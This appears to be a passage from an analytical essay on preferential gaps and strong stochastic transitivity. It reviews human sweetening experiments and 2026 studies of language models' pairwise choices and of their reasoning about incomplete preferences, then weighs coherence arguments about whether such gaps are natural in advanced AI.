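Such a test would be easy to run. A researcher could search for two dissimilar lotteries that Centaur picks about equally often, improve one slightly, and read off the probabilities that Centaur picks the improved lottery over its original and over the other lottery. To match the students in the lottery experiment, those probabilities would have to be about 95% and 78%, respectively.

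One of the experiments that Binz and colleagues analyzed would suit a similar test. Participants chose between two products, each with a positive or negative rating from four experts. Changing one negative rating to positive makes a product better and in no way worse. The three models in the original study add up a product's weighted ratings and apply a softmax to the totals, so none could represent a weakened response to the extra positive rating. Binz and colleagues improved a fourth model by looking for choices that Centaur predicted well and the model predicted badly. The same search could show whether single-score models fail mainly on comparisons between a sweetened product and a dissimilar one.

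### Language models and strong transitivity

Most language models have not trained on records of this kind, and their training doesn't directly aim to match how often people pick each option. Their choices can still show whether violations of strong stochastic transitivity are common in trained networks.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open-weight models four choice tasks, each covering all 1,225 pairs from a set of 50 items. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the US city with more inhabitants, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers presented every pair to each model repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

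To test for a single ordering, Chawla and colleagues ranked the items in every triple by their average win rates. They measured how far the first item's win frequency against the third fell below the larger of the other two frequencies (first against second and second against third), counting any other result as zero. They then compared the average shortfall with the average shortfalls in 1,000 simulated sets of choices. In the simulations, the win probability for each pair depended only on the gap between the two items' average win rates, so any shortfall came from chance.

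The models' shortfalls were larger than chance would produce in nearly all cases, even when Chawla and colleagues analyzed each wording and order of presentation separately. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

This test could miss a preferential gap. The traveler's average win rates are 73.5% for Paris with the bonus, 49% for Rome and 27.5% for plain Paris. When the trips are ranked in that order, the shortfall is zero, because Paris with the bonus beats plain Paris 95% of the time, while it beats Rome only 52% of the time and Rome beats plain Paris 50% of the time. If plain Paris ranked above Rome, the shortfall would be 43 points. The traveler chooses equally often between Rome and plain Paris, but plain Paris has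 a lower average because it nearly always loses to Paris with the bonus. A researcher looking for gaps should therefore directly compare how often A+ beats B with how often A+ beats A.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single utility, however noisy, can explain the models' choices. That is true only if the noise is independent and identically distributed, as their definition of random-utility models requires. A moderate utility model, for example, assigns one utility to each option and can still violate strong transitivity. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish correlated noise from several orderings.

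### Several orderings and a coin flip

Their own explanation is that a language model contains several orderings, each complete and consistent, and draws one of them for each comparison. Within ordering k, the probability of picking i over j is

P(i over j) = α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × σ(s(i, k) − s(j, k))

Here σ is the logistic curve, s(i, k) is the score of item i in that ordering, and α(k) is the probability of choosing by a fair coin flip instead of by the scores. Chawla and colleagues added the coin flip because language models often refuse to choose in hard moral cases and may say they are picking at random.

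The coin flip is equally likely for every pair in an ordering, whether the comparison is hard or easy, so it isn't a preferential gap. If Paris and Rome have equal scores, the bonus raises Paris's chance of being chosen by as much against Rome as against plain Paris. A single ordering with coin flips therefore satisfies strong transitivity and can't produce the mark of a gap.

Two orderings can produce combined frequencies of 50%, 95% and 52%. Suppose they have equal weight and no coin flips, one favors Paris by 6.1 in log-odds, the other favors Rome by the same amount, and the bonus adds 2.94 in each. A language model could therefore have gaps even if several orderings fit its choices, just as a mixture of people with firm rankings can produce the same frequencies as people who can't decide.

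The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, but it doesn't account for all the violations. The table compares the average shortfall beyond chance, for a typical wording and order of presentation, with the effective number of orderings in the fitted mixture. That number is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight.

| Model | Task | Excess shortfall, in points | Effective orderings |
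|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | moral dilemmas | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | half-lives | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | half-lives | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | half-lives | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | moral dilemmas | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | city populations | 0.02 | 1.1 |

OLMo's answers about half-lives violated strong transitivity almost as much as DeepSeek's moral choices, but the best fit to OLMo's answers has only one ordering, and a single ordering can't produce such violations. Something else must explain them, and noise that depends on the pair is an obvious candidate. High counts of orderings are also uncertain. The fitting procedure allowed at most five, and in trials on simulated data it worked well with up to four but less well with five.

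The factual tasks give the strongest reason not to read such violations as gaps. Each isotope in the test has a measured half-life and each city has a population, so any two isotopes or any two cities have a true order. DeepSeek-R1 14B nevertheless violated strong transitivity in 5.7% of the population triples, and in 13.8% of those that included Denver. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but in the fitted mixture two orderings with a combined weight of 41% ranked it third, and the ordering with the most weight ranked it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. Errors about particular items can evidently produce violations without any conflict of values, and such errors could also explain some violations in the moral and humor tasks.

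### Comparison with human moral choices

For the moral dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine, a large experiment on whom self-driving cars should spare. One ordering, with 59% of the weight, gives priority to children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, gives doctors and executives priority over them. The third, with the remaining 15%, is harder to interpret. Because the data pool many participants, the three orderings may belong to different people.

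Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which resembled the most common human one with a rank correlation of 0.68. A model that matched the pooled human choice frequencies would have kept the minority's 26%. Gemma 4 learned a similar ranking but did not reproduce how much people disagree. The older and smaller Gemma 3 12B had about two orderings, but neither matched either of the two main human orderings. The amount of variation in a language model's choices is therefore a poor guide to whether that variation resembles people's.

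The records also lack most signs of hesitation. Chawla and colleagues forced a choice and discarded any output that didn't name one of the two options, which would include refusals. In the human data on jokes, people could originally answer that neither joke was funnier, but Chawla and colleagues kept only the definite choices. Refusals might have helped show where a model treats two options as incomparable, although they can also come from safety training.

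### Reasoning about someone else's gaps

Language models can also answer questions about written descriptions of incomplete preferences. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave such descriptions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight OSS-120B, and asked questions that the descriptions sometimes left open. An answer to an open question counted as correct only if the model said that the information didn't settle it.

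In one task, the models were given a person's ranking of single items and asked about bundles of them. Suppose bundle B contains only the person's favorite item, and bundle A contains their second and third favorites. A has more items, but none as good as the one in B, so the ranking doesn't show which bundle the person prefers. All four models nearly always picked the bundle with the best single item, even when it had only that item and the other had 20. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption, and the results hardly changed when answers that did mention it were counted as correct.

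We can sweeten A by adding the person's fourth favorite item to make A+. A+ is clearly better than A, but the ranking of items still doesn't settle whether it is better than B. A model that looks for the best single item would predict that the person prefers B to both A and A+. The sweetening doesn't change the comparison with B, yet the model's answers describe a complete ranking of the three bundles. Insensitivity to a sweetening therefore indicates a gap only if the chooser didn't already have a clear preference between A and B.

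The models had a different problem when the description listed comparisons for only some pairs of items. To tell whether a person prefers one item to another, a model has to look for a chain of stated preferences that connects them. Claude and Gemini often gave a definite answer where no chain existed, for instance by counting how many other items each of the two beat. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to stop searching too soon and declare items incomparable when a chain did exist, which partly explains their high scores on the open questions.

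Adding a multiple-choice option for insufficient information helped Gemini recognize open questions, but it led Claude to choose that option even when the description settled the answer. People also answer differently depending on whether they can defer, so a model's use of "can't compare" is hard to interpret without also testing it on questions that have answers.

These are errors in reasoning about a description, and they are little evidence of a model's own choice frequencies. A model could wrongly report that a person prefers B to A and still pick A and B equally often when choosing for itself. A model that correctly answers that the description leaves the matter open could still pick B every time when forced to choose. "Incomparable" also has a weaker meaning in the bundle task than in the definition of a preferential gap, because the person may have a complete preference between the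 two bundles that the description doesn't mention.

### Whether the pattern would be unnatural in an advanced AI

Whether AI systems can have preferential gaps matters for coherence arguments, according to which an agent will sometimes choose strategies that are worse by its own standards unless it acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. In a post on the forum LessWrong, EJT disputes these arguments partly by describing an agent with a preferential gap. Such an agent could choose arbitrarily between A and B and still prefer A+ to A.

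One objection is that such behavior would be unnatural in an advanced AI. The system would have to pick A over B half the time, A+ over B half the time, and A+ over A every time. According to the objection, if A were a Fabergé egg and B a long-lost wedding album, a capable system would try to work out which was more valuable, especially when the stakes were high. Its network also has to produce a choice somehow, and a learned procedure seems more likely to favor one option than to choose at random. The usual reply is that people are generally intelligent and seem to have incomplete preferences, so an intelligent system with such preferences is at least possible.

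The experiments support the reply only in part. People respond less to an improvement when the alternative is hard to compare, but they seldom ignore the improvement. Busemeyer's two-cent sweetening against a high-risk gamble came closest to the objection's figures. The results also do not establish that the participants had preferential gaps, since the difficulty of comparing the options could explain the results on its own.

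A gap doesn't require the exact figures of 50%, 50% and 100% in the objection. Those figures would be surprising in a trained network, and a softmax can't produce the 100% at all. The sign of a gap is that adding the bonus to A doesn't change how often the agent picks it over B, whatever that frequency is. For example, an agent with a gap might pick A over B 70% of the time because A comes to mind more readily, and pick A+ over B 70% of the time for the same reason. A learned procedure that leans towards one option can have this property if the cause of the lean is unrelated to the bonus.

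Whether something close to the pattern is natural also depends on the training. A flexible clone with enough data will tend towards human frequencies, whatever they are, without any special instruction to toss a coin. Chawla and colleagues also found that frequencies no single-score model can produce are common in language models that nobody trained to have them. This weakens the claim that training naturally leads to one score per option, but these frequencies need not involve sweetening, and on factual questions they reflect mistakes.

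The objection is more persuasive for systems that developers train to maximize reward or run with greedy choice, since both can turn a slight lean into a firm choice. The pattern can also disappear as it did with Hosseini and colleagues' bundles, where the models filled in a missing preference with a simple rule and applied it almost without exception. A system that treated its own hard choices this way would look decisive, even though the rule would not have identified the more valuable option.

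Researchers could test the claim that more thought would settle the choice by giving a model increasing amounts of time to reason about A against B and A+ against B, with A+ against A as a check that it values the improvement. If limited reasoning caused the difficulty, A+ should beat a B worth the same as A more often as reasoning time increased. If the frequencies for A and A+ against B remained close to each other and far from 0% and 100%, more thought would not have settled the choice. Some of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested, including DeepSeek-R1 14B and OLMo 3 7B, reason at length before answering, and they still violated strong transitivity in every task. But these models are small, and the experiment didn't vary how long they reasoned.
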